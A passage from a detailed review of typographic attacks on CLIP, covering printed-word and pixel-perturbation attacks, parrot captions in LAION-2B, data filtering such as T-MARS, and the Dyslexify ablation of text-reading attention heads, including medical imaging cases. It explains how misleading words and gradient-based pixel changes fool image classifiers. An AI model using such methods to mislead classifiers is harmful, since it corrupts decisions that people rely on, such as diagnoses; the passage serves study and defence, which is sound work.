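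The printed words were also large. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tried smaller ones. On a picture of a Ford Model T, a small "bike" made CLIP less certain but did not change its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" or "oxcart" did. The paper describes CLIP's behavior as "read first, look later", but if CLIP put reading first, a legible word should determine the answer at any size, and the small "bike" did not. The example fits better with CLIP adding together evidence from the word and the car, although the wording changed along with the size.

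### The forced-choice objection

Readers on AI forums soon objected to the way people described these results. They argued that the picture contains both an apple and a note, and that CLIP may well represent both. But zero-shot classification assigns the picture only one name from a list, and ImageNet's list has no "apple with a note saying iPod". Saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" therefore overstates the result. The near certainty of the "iPod" label doesn't refute this, because a small gap between two CLIP scores is enough to produce it.

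If the objection is right, CLIP should do better when the candidate answers mention the note. Informal demonstrations at the time suggested that better-worded captions did make the attacks much less effective. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Language-biased image classification*. They printed each of 150 words in red across the middle of each of 274 pictures, which gave 41,100 images. The words were 138 specific names, like "dog", and 12 broad categories, like "animal". They then counted how often adding a word changed CLIP's answer.

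In the table, X is the candidate answer and Y is the word printed on the picture.

| Caption | Specific word, specific answers | Broad word, specific answers | Specific word, broad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a X" | 74.0% | 41.2% | 28.3% |
| "a red word label over a picture of a X" | 66.2% | 44.2% | 29.6% |
| "a text that says X" | 88.2% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| A caption stating that the word Y appears in red on a picture of X | 34.9% | 35.3% | 31.0% |

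The printed word was among the possible answers only in the first column of figures. There, a caption that mentioned a red word without naming it helped a little, while a caption that named the word cut the number of changed answers by more than half. This makes sense because every candidate caption then contains the printed word, which raises all the scores by about the same amount, so the rest of the picture determines which caption scores highest. Using this as a defence requires knowing the attack word in advance.

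About a third of the answers still changed, which Lemesle and colleagues consider a high rate. However, it is close to the rates in the other two columns, where CLIP could not choose the printed word. Naming the word therefore seems to have removed most of CLIP's tendency to choose it. The remaining changes include any switch from one wrong or doubtful answer to another. In the original test, CLIP tended to have been less confident about the answers that changed, particularly when the printed word was not an option.

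Ambiguous wording cannot fully explain the attacks, though. Goh and colleagues measured the success rates on 1,000 pictures with a classifier that uses no captions and was trained on CLIP's neurons with ImageNet's labels. It learned what a waste container is from photographs, yet the word "trash" still misled it 95.4% of the time. It did have to choose a single class, so that part of the objection still applies.

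*Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022) argues that better captions cannot solve the problem, because the bias is in the image vector before CLIP compares it with any candidate answer. Lemesle and colleagues' results are evidence against the strong form of this claim, since a better caption removed more than half of the changes. But the image encoder never receives the candidate answers, so a caption that mentions the note can help only if the image vector still contains information about the apple.

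### What the image vector still contained

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, provide the best evidence that the unmodified CLIP vector held enough information to identify both the picture and the word printed on it. They printed random words on ImageNet pictures and compared the vectors with those of about 20,000 candidates. In 90% of cases, the closest clean picture was the same picture without the word. In 99%, the closest image of a word on a white background was the one showing the right word. The 90% result does not by itself show that CLIP still recognized the object, because colors and background make finding the same photograph easier than naming the object in it.

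Their next experiment addresses this. They trained a matrix W that turns CLIP's vectors of 512 numbers into vectors of 256 numbers and ignores writing as far as possible. Training moved the vector of a picture with a printed word closer to the vector of the clean picture, and away from the vector of the typed word. It also kept the following penalty small:

R(W) = ‖I − WWᵀ‖

The penalty is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. W then keeps some directions of the original space and discards the rest, without stretching the ones it keeps. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 50.4% with the penalty and 12.9% without it.

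Materzyńska and colleagues tested W on 180 photographs of 20 objects with 8 different attack words. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of the photographs, and in 77.2% after W removed much of the information about the writing from the image vector. W is a fixed matrix and cannot add information about a particular photograph, so in many of CLIP's errors the image vector already contained the information needed to name the object. W lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, which was 56.7% without it. On ImageNet pictures with a printed word, it raised accuracy from 33.0% to 40.6%, a smaller gain than on the photographs.

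The ability to read was fairly compact, since a second matrix, trained to keep the writing instead, worked best with only 64 numbers. Reading also did not depend on knowing the word. When Materzyńska and colleagues gave CLIP images of random letter strings, it matched 62% of them to the right typed string out of 20,000, compared with 76% for real words. *Dyslexify*, a later study of the encoder's internal structure, fits with these findings and traces the written words to particular components in the second half of the encoder's layers.

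Stanislav Fort's *Pixels still beat text* (2021) compared text with a different kind of attack. Fort wrote class names on paper and pasted images of them onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as "bird" and "truck". With the correct name on each picture, CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 pictures rose from 87.37% to 100%. With a wrong name, CLIP typically answered with the pasted name.

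Fort then made a conventional adversarial attack on the same pictures. A program computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the score of a chosen class, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats this until the model's answer changes. This usually took fewer than 100 steps, and the changes were almost invisible. In one example, a sticker had made the model classify a bird as a "deer", and the pixel changes made it answer "automobile" with 98% confidence. The attack also worked on pictures with correct stickers, which the model had classified with perfect accuracy.

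To test whether the changes had simply made the sticker unreadable to CLIP, Fort restricted them to the area outside the sticker. CLIP still answered "automobile" with 96% confidence, even though the word was untouched. Changes of the same size restricted to the sticker often failed to flip the answer. In one of these failures, the probability CLIP gave to the bird beneath the sticker rose, which Fort interprets as a sign that damage to the word had weakened its influence on the answer.

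These are only individual examples, but they are further evidence against the idea that CLIP always favors text. They are weaker evidence of how well CLIP represented the bird, because pixel attacks also fool it when there is no sticker. Fort also thinks the sticker should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. That seems right, since anyone can see the word on the sticker but would not notice the pixel changes.

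The objectors were therefore largely right about what CLIP represented. But the standard captions still produced the wrong answer, which is a problem for anyone using CLIP to sort photographs of objects.

### The comparison with the Stroop effect

People are also affected by words that contradict what they see. In the Stroop effect, described in 1935, people are slower to name the color of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. In a related effect, picture-word interference, people are slower to categorize a picture with a mismatched word on it. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, asking it to classify color words by the color of their letters, it made errors at a very high rate.

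"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" notes that people can take longer over a conflicting word and usually still get the color right, while CLIP cannot slow down for a harder picture. The instructions also differ. People in a Stroop experiment know that they should name the ink color, but CLIP has to match an image to a caption, and both "red" and "blue" are reasonable captions for the word "red" in blue letters. Part of CLIP's error rate may therefore reflect an unclear task, as with the apple.

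Lemesle and colleagues also tested whether closeness in meaning affects CLIP as it does people. In people, a word interferes more when its meaning is close to that of the picture, so "cat" on a picture of a dog should cause more trouble than "chair". The usual explanation is that words and pictures activate the same store of meanings, and the person has to select between two that compete. The researchers measured how close each printed word was in meaning to CLIP's original answer, and found that the closeness was about the same whether or not the word had changed the answer.

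Lemesle and colleagues found that the relation between the word and the original picture had no visible effect on whether the answer changed. This is consistent with the "trash" attack, where the word's meaning affected which answer won because CLIP connected "trash" with the class "waste container".

Lemesle and colleagues also compared the image vectors directly. Printing the word "animal" on every picture made all the vectors more alike, and the pattern of similarities between them was much the same when the word was "person". If CLIP represented the written word "animal" in the same way as a picture of an animal, the word should have affected animal pictures differently from the rest. The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder has no shared representation of written words and pictured objects.

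That conclusion is too strong, because CLIP's image encoder did connect a written word with the look of the thing, although much more weakly than the whole model connected a typed word with it. The Spider-Man neuron is evidence of this, and so is another experiment by Materzyńska and colleagues. They replaced the typed class names with images of the printed names and used only the image encoder to match photographs to them. It chose correctly for 10.6% of ImageNet pictures, where guessing would give 0.1%, and for 15.6% of pictures of 365 kinds of places. With typed names, the figures were 56.7% and 37.3%.

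## LAION-2B: captions that repeat the words printed in the picture

If CLIP learned to read from captions that repeat printed words, its training data should contain many of them. OpenAI has not released that data, but outsiders can check LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images that other groups have used to train models like CLIP. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on the whole collection and compared the words it found with the captions. They call a caption that repeats at least one word printed in its image a parrot caption.

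### Why repeated words reward reading

Suppose a training batch contains ten pictures of mugs with different slogans, and each caption repeats its mug's slogan. A model that recognizes mugs perfectly can narrow the choice for each picture to those ten captions, but it has to read the slogan to find the right one.

The training loss for one image is the negative logarithm of p, the share that the softmax gives to the true caption:

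loss = −ln p

Without reading, the model can reliably reach a p of at most 1/10 for a mug, which gives a loss of about 2.30. If reading raises p to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it favors reading here.

Reading can also leave the model with little reason to learn what the object looks like. If c is the CLIP score of the true pair and s is the scale factor, the loss changes with c at this rate:

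∂loss/∂c = −s(1 − p)

The size of this rate determines how strongly training pulls the image and its caption together. It is 0.9s when p is 0.1, but only 0.01s when p is 0.99. Once the model can identify the caption from the slogan, it learns almost nothing more from that pair, even about what a mug looks like.

Contrastive models normally learn to recognize objects before they learn to read. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion captioned web images, and tested them at 32 points during training. To test reading, they made 3,000 images that each showed a written sentence and checked whether the model matched each image to the same sentence in typed form. Object recognition accuracy on ImageNet rose from the start, but reading accuracy began to rise only after about 200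 million training samples. It then rose abruptly and eventually passed 70%.

This order fits the mug example. Early in training, a model can lower its loss a lot by telling mugs from dogs. Reading becomes more useful once the remaining errors come from confusing one mug with another.

### Counting the shared words

For each pair, Lin and colleagues computed the overlap between the caption and the embedded text:

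overlap = (different words found in both the caption and the image) / (different words in the caption)

One caption in LAION-2B is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". The first four of its seven words appear in the image, so the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. Extra text in the image doesn't lower the overlap, because the formula divides by the number of words in the caption.

| LAION-2B | Images | Share of all images |
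|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,985 million | 100% |
| Images that contain text | 1,084 million | 54.6% |
| Images that share an exact word with their caption | 664 million | 33.4% |

About 61% of the images with text share an exact word with their caption. Over the whole collection, 15% of caption words exactly match a word in the image, and 30% match if small differences in spelling are allowed (a fuzzy match). The exact count misses words that the program misread, while the fuzzy count may include different words with similar spellings.

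Lin and colleagues give higher figures in their introduction, where they say over 90% of captions repeat a word from the picture, and in their conclusion, where they describe almost half of the captions as biased towards repeating the text. Their table supports only a third. Even that third includes weak cases, because a caption counts as a parrot caption if the only word it shares with the picture is "the".

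A check by hand gave a similar result. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by what linked the image to its caption:

| What matched the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The visual content, in an image without text | 46.7% |
| Only the text, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
| Both the text and the visual content | 19.1% |
| The visual content, in an image with unrelated text | 9.8% |
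| Nothing | 3.7% |

The printed text matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs. In half of these, a model could also learn something about the object from the picture. The overlap measure can't be used to identify that half, because a book cover and a printed mug can have the same overlap with their captions.

### Painting out the words

To find out how much the printed words contribute to the CLIP score, Lin and colleagues painted them out, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they did the same to areas where other images had text. They then computed the scores with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, using the original captions.

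| Version of the image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Contains no text | 0.322 |
| Contains text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for the shared words | 0.334 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |

Painting out the shared words lowered the mean score by 0.037, while the control lowered it by 0.002. Painting out the rest of the text made little further difference. The high scores therefore came mainly from words that matched the caption, and much less from the presence of writing in general. The gap of 0.035 between the shared-word version and its control is large for a CLIP score, since it would multiply the odds by about 32 in a choice between two labels.

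Some images scored higher without their text. For example, a name printed on a bag can lower the image's score even when the caption matches the bag.

These averages describe LAION-2B and may not hold for web images in general. LAION-2B's creators had already discarded pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28, so it probably overrepresents pairs that scored well because of text in the image.

### Training on captions that repeat the text

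Lin and colleagues next trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B, using the same settings for all subsets of the same size. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training pairs | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Text in every image, never repeated in the caption | 19.3% | 34.9% |
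| Text in every image, overlap of at least 0.3 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Text in every image, every caption word repeated from it | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Images with text were nearly as useful as randomly chosen images if their captions did not repeat the text. When the captions contained only the text in the image, the model did barely better than guessing, which would give 0.1% accuracy. Models with a vision transformer as the image encoder showed the same pattern.

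Training on images with text taught the models to match a typed word to an image of that word. Higher overlap between the captions and the text in the images did not make them better at this, possibly because captions with high overlap tend to be shorter.

Lin and colleagues conclude that parrot captions harm the training data more than embedded text does. But the harm could come from a lack of objects in the images rather than from the repetition, because the subsets also differ in what the images show. An image whose caption only repeats its text is often a poster, a book cover or a slide, from which a model can learn little about objects such as dogs or trucks.

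Maini and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and their original web captions to separate the two explanations. They printed text on some photographs and replaced others with unrelated pictures, then added each kind of pair to a base training set. The number of training steps stayed the same, so bad pairs took training time away from good ones. The table gives the change in accuracy on ten ImageNet classes per million added pairs.

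| Added pairs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching photograph | +0.23 |
| Matching photograph with unrelated text | +0.24 |
| Matching photograph with its own title printed on it | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture | −0.80 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption's title printed on it | −0.89 |

Printing the title on a matching photograph did no harm, even though the base set for that comparison included 90,000 text-only pairs to give the model a reason to read. Pairs in which the text was the only link to the caption were about as harmful as pairs with the wrong picture. The runs were short and the test had only ten classes, but the result suggests that much of the harm in the LAION experiment came from the missing objects. Photographs with repeated titles could still teach a model to read as well as to recognize objects, which would leave it open to typographic attacks.

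### How CLIP scores select the data for later models

The filter that produced LAION-2B creates a feedback loop. It uses scores from OpenAI's CLIP, which are high for images whose printed text matches the caption, so these images are more likely to pass. A new model trained on the filtered collection then gets more training in reading. If developers use that model to filter the next collection, its scores will again favor images with matching text.

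Lin and colleagues showed that the CLIP score can be very misleading in this situation. They grouped image-caption pairs by how far the score fell when they painted out all the text in the image, and trained a model on 3 million pairs from each group.

| Fall in CLIP score without the text | Mean original CLIP score | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
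| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The group with the highest CLIP scores produced the worst model, but developers still have a good reason to filter by CLIP score. On an unfiltered pool of 128 million web pairs, Maini and colleagues report that keeping the top-scoring 30% raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. On a sample of 64 million pairs from LAION, already filtered this way, keeping the top half lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7%. The first filter probably removes many captions unrelated to their images, leaving few for the second to remove.

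CC12M's makers selected its image-caption pairs by rules, without using CLIP. Among its images with text, 16% of caption words exactly match words in the picture, compared with 28% in LAION-2B. When Lin and colleagues trained a model only on CC12M images with text, it reached 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.5% for a model trained on a random sample. The same restriction on LAION-2B lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 7.1%.

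They also point out that painting out the shared words lowered the mean CLIP score in CC12M by only 0.013. This is weaker evidence, because that mean includes the 63% of images that contain no text. If the scores for those images did not change, the mean for images with text fell by about 0.035, nearly the same as in LAION-2B. CC12M has less repetition, but CLIP may depend just as much on text in the images that contain it.

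Models trained on data filtered by CLIP score may also inherit CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs of objects beside sticky notes with misleading words. Several were ViT-B/16 models trained for the same number of samples on data from one pool of 1.28 billion web pairs, but their developers had filtered the pool differently.

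| Filter | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the attack word |
|---|---|---|
| Captions related to ImageNet classes | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| None | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| LAION's method | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| CLIP score | 98.5% | 71.2% |

The filter in the last row used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scored only 40.1% on the attacked images. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with this model made the new model vulnerable too. The row above is consistent with this explanation. LAION's method also uses CLIP scores, but from OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32, which scored 60.8% on the attacked images, and the resulting model was less vulnerable. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as LAION's removal of non-English captions.

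But CLIP filtering cannot be the only cause. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.7%, far below every model in the table, although OpenAI collected its training data before CLIP existed. A ViT-B/16 trained on MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's dataset, scored 58.7%. Meta selected pairs by matching captions to a list of terms and did not use CLIP scores.

### Whether the more robust models are weaker readers

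A model that cannot read the attack word will not be misled by it, which seems to be why small models resist typographic attacks. With only 128 million training samples, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 88.1% with the word covered and 89.8% with it visible. A model trained on CLIP-filtered data scored 91.3% and 90.7%. Neither lost appreciable accuracy, so the filter made no difference to how vulnerable they were.

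Park and colleagues examined 114 public CLIP models and found that the ability to read text in images appeared abruptly once ImageNet accuracy reached about 40%. The two small models are well below this level. A model trained on the unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion pairs is only just above it, at 45.9%, so its strong result on the attacked images may be partly due to weak reading.

This explanation is harder to apply to larger models. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested ViT-L/14 models trained for about 13 billion samples, far more than the 200 million at which reading appeared in Park and colleagues' runs. Accuracy on the attacked images was 74.7% with unfiltered data, 74.9% with LAION's method and 57.6% with the CLIP filter. The 17-point gap between the unfiltered and CLIP-filtered models is about the same as for the smaller ViT-B/16 models. Filtering by CLIP score therefore probably affects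 more than whether a model has begun to read, although the CLIP-filtered model might still read better than the unfiltered one.

Lin and colleagues' measure of reading also counts against the simple explanation, because the model that matched written words more strongly was the more robust one. They computed the mean CLIP score between typed words and images of the same words, which was 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B. On the attacked photographs, the LAION model scored 74.7% and OpenAI's scored 60.8%. This comparison is only suggestive, because raw CLIP scores from different models may not be on the same scale. A better reading test would measure how often each model scores the right word above a wrong one.

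ImageNet accuracy cannot replace a reading test. Lin and colleagues' models, trained on parrot captions, learned to match written words to typed ones even when their ImageNet accuracy was close to 1%. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' result, because Lin's test used single words while Park's required picking a whole sentence out of 3,000. But the 40% level describes models trained on ordinary mixtures of web data and would not hold for every dataset. Giving all the models in the SCAM comparison the same reading test would directly check how well they read.

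### What it costs to remove the text

The simplest remedy is to discard every image with text. Lin and colleagues did this with LAION-2B, then kept pairs with high scores for both CLIP and visual appeal and removed duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A model trained on them had a mean score of only 0.163 for matching written words to typed ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP and 66.6% for the model trained on LAION-2B.

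The training set without text has 107 million pairs. OpenAI had about four times as many and LAION-2B has nearly 19 times as many, so the difference in accuracy does not measure the effect of removing text. In the runs with equal amounts of data, images without text gave better accuracy than randomly chosen ones. A fair comparison would use 107 million pairs that include text and are otherwise selected just as carefully.

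The drawback is clearer on tasks that require reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images and write captions, on subsets of 3 million pairs. They then trained each version further on each task. The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people, and higher is better.

| Training pairs | Questions about ordinary photos | Questions that need reading | Captions for ordinary photos | Captions that need reading |
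|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% | 15.4% | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| No text in the images | 71.2% | 13.7% | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Text in every image | 68.9% | 19.1% | 108.9 | 92.1 |
| CLIP score falls by 0.3 or more without the text | 64.2% | 18.4% | 95.3 | 91.1 |

Removing the images with text hardly improved results on ordinary photos, but it made the model clearly worse at reading. Training only on images with text had the opposite effect. On all four tasks, the pairs most dominated by text (last row) gave worse results than ordinary images with text, so there is little reason to keep them even for a model that has to read.

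Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to remove pairs whose caption matches only the text in the image, while keeping images that also show the object. A program locates the text without reading it and covers it with the average color of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores the covered image against the original caption, and the filter discards the pairs with the lowest scores. A photo of a printed mug should pass because the mug is still visible, while a book cover with nothing but a title should fail. Training uses the original, uncovered images.

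In the sample of 500 pairs, T-MARS discarded 95 of the 103 images where only the text matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 images where both the text and the visual content matched. A simpler rule, which discards any image whose text matches part of the caption, kept 21 of the 96. T-MARS also discarded 76 of the 234 images that had no text and matched their caption, because CLIP gave them low scores.

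On the unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS raised ImageNet accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary CLIP filter and 29.4% for the simpler rule. The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points over the CLIP filter comes from combining T-MARS with a second filter. These results measure recognition, not resistance to typographic attacks. The photos of mugs that T-MARS keeps still show the slogans, so reading the text helps a model trained on them.

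The trade-off between reading and seeing may also be less severe with more data and larger models. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image encoders on two billion MetaCLIP images without captions, then connected them to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions. As they increased training for their largest encoder from one billion to eight billion images, counting repeats, its answers about text and charts kept improving, eventually matching those of a CLIP encoder of the same size, with no marked loss on other questions. Training on a higher proportion of images with text was especially helpful.

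An image encoder can therefore learn to represent writing without captions that repeat it. Such captions could still explain how CLIP learned to read, since CLIP also has to connect the writing with typed words. In Fan and colleagues' system, the language model could learn that connection later, during training on questions and answers.

### Newer datasets and machine-written captions

More recent filtering has probably not removed the parrot captions. Park and colleagues expect DataComp-1B to contain many of them but did not count them. Many developers now replace web captions with longer descriptions written by a vision-language model, especially to train image generators.

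Longer captions make the overlap measure harder to interpret. In MMC4, a collection that places images within longer passages of web text, 50% of the images contain text, about the same share as in LAION-2B. But exact matches cover only 3% of the words, partly because the passages are much longer than captions. A machine-written caption that described the mug in detail and also quoted its slogan would lower the overlap in the same way, but the slogan would still distinguish this mug from the other nine.

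Machine-written captions often get the printed words wrong. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, split captions from seven such datasets into separate claims and had two vision-language models check each claim against the image. The models rejected 31% and 35% of the claims about written text, more than for any other kind of claim, and 7% and 10% of the claims about which objects were present. In a new set of captions that Oh and colleagues produced for about 490 million images, the models rejected only 6% and 17% of the claims about written text, so the result depends substantially on which model does the checking.

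These rates measure whether the captions are correct, not how many of their words are printed in the image. They still matter for the text shortcut, because reading a slogan helps a contrastive model less in matching the image to its caption when the caption misquotes it. More accurate captions could therefore make reading more useful during training, though their longer descriptions also give the model more to learn about the object.

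## The attention heads that carry written words through CLIP

Captions that repeat printed words help explain why CLIP learned to read. In *Dyslexify*, first released in August 2025, Lorenz Hufe and colleagues looked for where in the image encoder this reading happens. They found a small set of attention heads that pass information about written words into the image vector. When they switched those heads off, typographic attacks worked much less often.

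### How a vision transformer builds its image vector

Hufe and colleagues studied five sizes of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. Each model's image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch with a vector called a patch token. It also has one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture and collects information layer by layer. After the last layer, the class token becomes the image vector that CLIP compares with captions.

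An attention head is the component that moves information between tokens. For the class token, a head gives every token a weight aⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and extracts some content vⱼ from each token. It then adds the weighted average to the class token:

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each layer has several heads in parallel (12 in the smallest model), and they can weight the patches differently. One might give most weight to an animal's face and another to lettering. The rest of the layer, a small network called an MLP, processes each token separately. A printed word can therefore reach the class token only through attention heads.

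### Objects appear gradually and words suddenly

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on vectors from inside a model to find out what information they contain. Hufe and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For every layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to name the object and the other to name the printed word.

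The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the layers, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Accuracy on both tasks tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the MLP.

The probe's 99% accuracy is for choosing among 100 known words in three fonts, so it doesn't mean that CLIP can read almost any text. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To find out, the researchers had to identify the heads responsible and interfere with them.

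### Choosing which heads to switch off

They began with 10,000 photographs that contained little text and printed words along the bottom, across the lowest two rows of patches. The typographic attention score of a head measures how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on those rows:

T = Σₓ [ (attention to text patches in picture x) / (attention to all patches in picture x) ]

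A head that spreads its attention evenly over a picture with 14 rows of patches will average 2/14, or 0.14, per picture. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the layers, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contained them.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also responded to text that nobody had added as an attack. Its attention to the patches was generally higher when a picture had a printed word on it. It was also high for a separate group of unaltered ImageNet-100 pictures, many of which had watermarks or copyright tags.

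A high score is not proof that a head responds to text. Because the words were always at the bottom, a head that favors the bottom edge for some other reason would score well too. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to decide the order in which to test the heads:

1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and switch it off, together with those already chosen.
2. If accuracy on attacked pictures does not improve, turn the head back on and try the next one.
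3. If it does improve, and accuracy on ordinary pictures is still less than one point below the original model's, leave the head off. If ordinary accuracy has fallen further than that, stop.
4. Stop as well after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

A switched-off head adds nothing to the class token but still works normally for the patch tokens. The procedure is greedy, making the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it can miss two heads that help only in combination.

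### Moving attention away from the patches

The class token can also give weight to itself, which brings in nothing new from the picture. In the chosen heads, Hufe and colleagues set this weight to a value α and rescaled the patch weights to add up to 1 − α:

new weight of patch t = (1 − α) · aₜ / (sum of all patch weights)

Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to the patches with the word and 0.3 to the other patches. Setting α to 0.7 reduces the word's share to 0.2 and the other patches' share to 0.1.

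Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. One figure caption in *Dyslexify* wrongly states that a higher α increases attention to the patches, which contradicts the formula and the main text. The experiment changes the flow of information inside the model while keeping the picture and its printed word the same, so it shows that these heads help to cause the wrong answers.

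### What the procedure achieved

In the table, "blurred" refers to a simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues tested for comparison. A text-detection program finds and blurs the writing in each picture before the picture goes to an unmodified CLIP model.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked pictures, no defence | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Change on ordinary pictures, heads off (points) |
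|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 |

Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures by 17 to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than one point. On three collections of attacked photographs from other researchers, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. The one-point limit applied only to ImageNet-100, and ViT-L lost slightly more on two other datasets (1.2 points on food and 1.7 on aircraft).

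Blurring protected every model better, by 2 to 11 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues answer that blurring takes extra computation for every picture and reveals nothing about how CLIP works. Both points are true, but someone who only wants protection still has good reason to choose blurring. The comparison may favor blurring somewhat, because the attack words were in standard printed fonts, which are easy to detect. There are no corresponding results for handwritten notes.

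Switching off the heads also makes the models worse at reading text when reading is useful. In a test where the model picks the word in an image from a short list, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the risk of an attack outweighs the value of reading.

### Words on skin lesions and marks on X-rays

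Classifying skin lesions doesn't seem to require reading text, because the diagnosis should come from the skin. Hufe and colleagues studied WhyLesionCLIP, a skin lesion model built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. They added misleading words to the test pictures and used one of the datasets, ISIC2019, to choose which attention heads to switch off.

| Dataset | Original pictures | With added words | With added words, heads off |
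|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The words lowered accuracy by at least 22 points on each of the first two datasets, and switching off the heads restored up to 19 points. On HAM10k, the model regained only 5 of the 16 points it had lost. BCN20k and HAM10k are harder because the model must choose among eight and seven diagnoses, respectively, while on ISIC2019 it only has to tell benign from malignant. ISIC2019 is not independent of the other two, because most of its images come from them.

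Training CLIP further for a medical specialty evidently does not remove its weakness to typographic attacks. The experiments don't measure how often this matters in a clinic, since the researchers added the words deliberately.

Marks on X-rays are a more ordinary concern, because radiographers routinely label images with an "R" or "L" to show the side of the body. *Dyslexify* reports that word probes did better on WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays, than on the skin model, and suggests that such markers in the training data may be the reason. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways, a probe doesn't show what a model relies on, and the heading inside the figure states the opposite of the text. The COVID-19 classifier described earlier is a better example, because text-like annotations demonstrably affected how its encoder compared scans.

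Marks can also cause errors without acting as labels. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on chest X-rays that they had classified correctly from the image alone. Adding an overlay to the image changed 61.7% of these answers, but only 16.5% of the changed answers matched the finding that the overlay implied. A misleading preliminary note, supplied as text, changed 78.1% of the answers, and 85.3% of the changed answers matched the note. *MC-CXR* classifies the overlay as visual context rather than text, so a defence that stops a model from reading might do little to prevent the errors it causes.

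### Other ways to protect the encoder

Researchers have tried to protect CLIP at several other points. PAINT, a method from 2022, retrains the model on artificially attacked pictures and then mixes the new weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ(original) + λ · θ(retrained)

A λ between 0 and 1 is meant to keep most of the new robustness without losing the model's other abilities.

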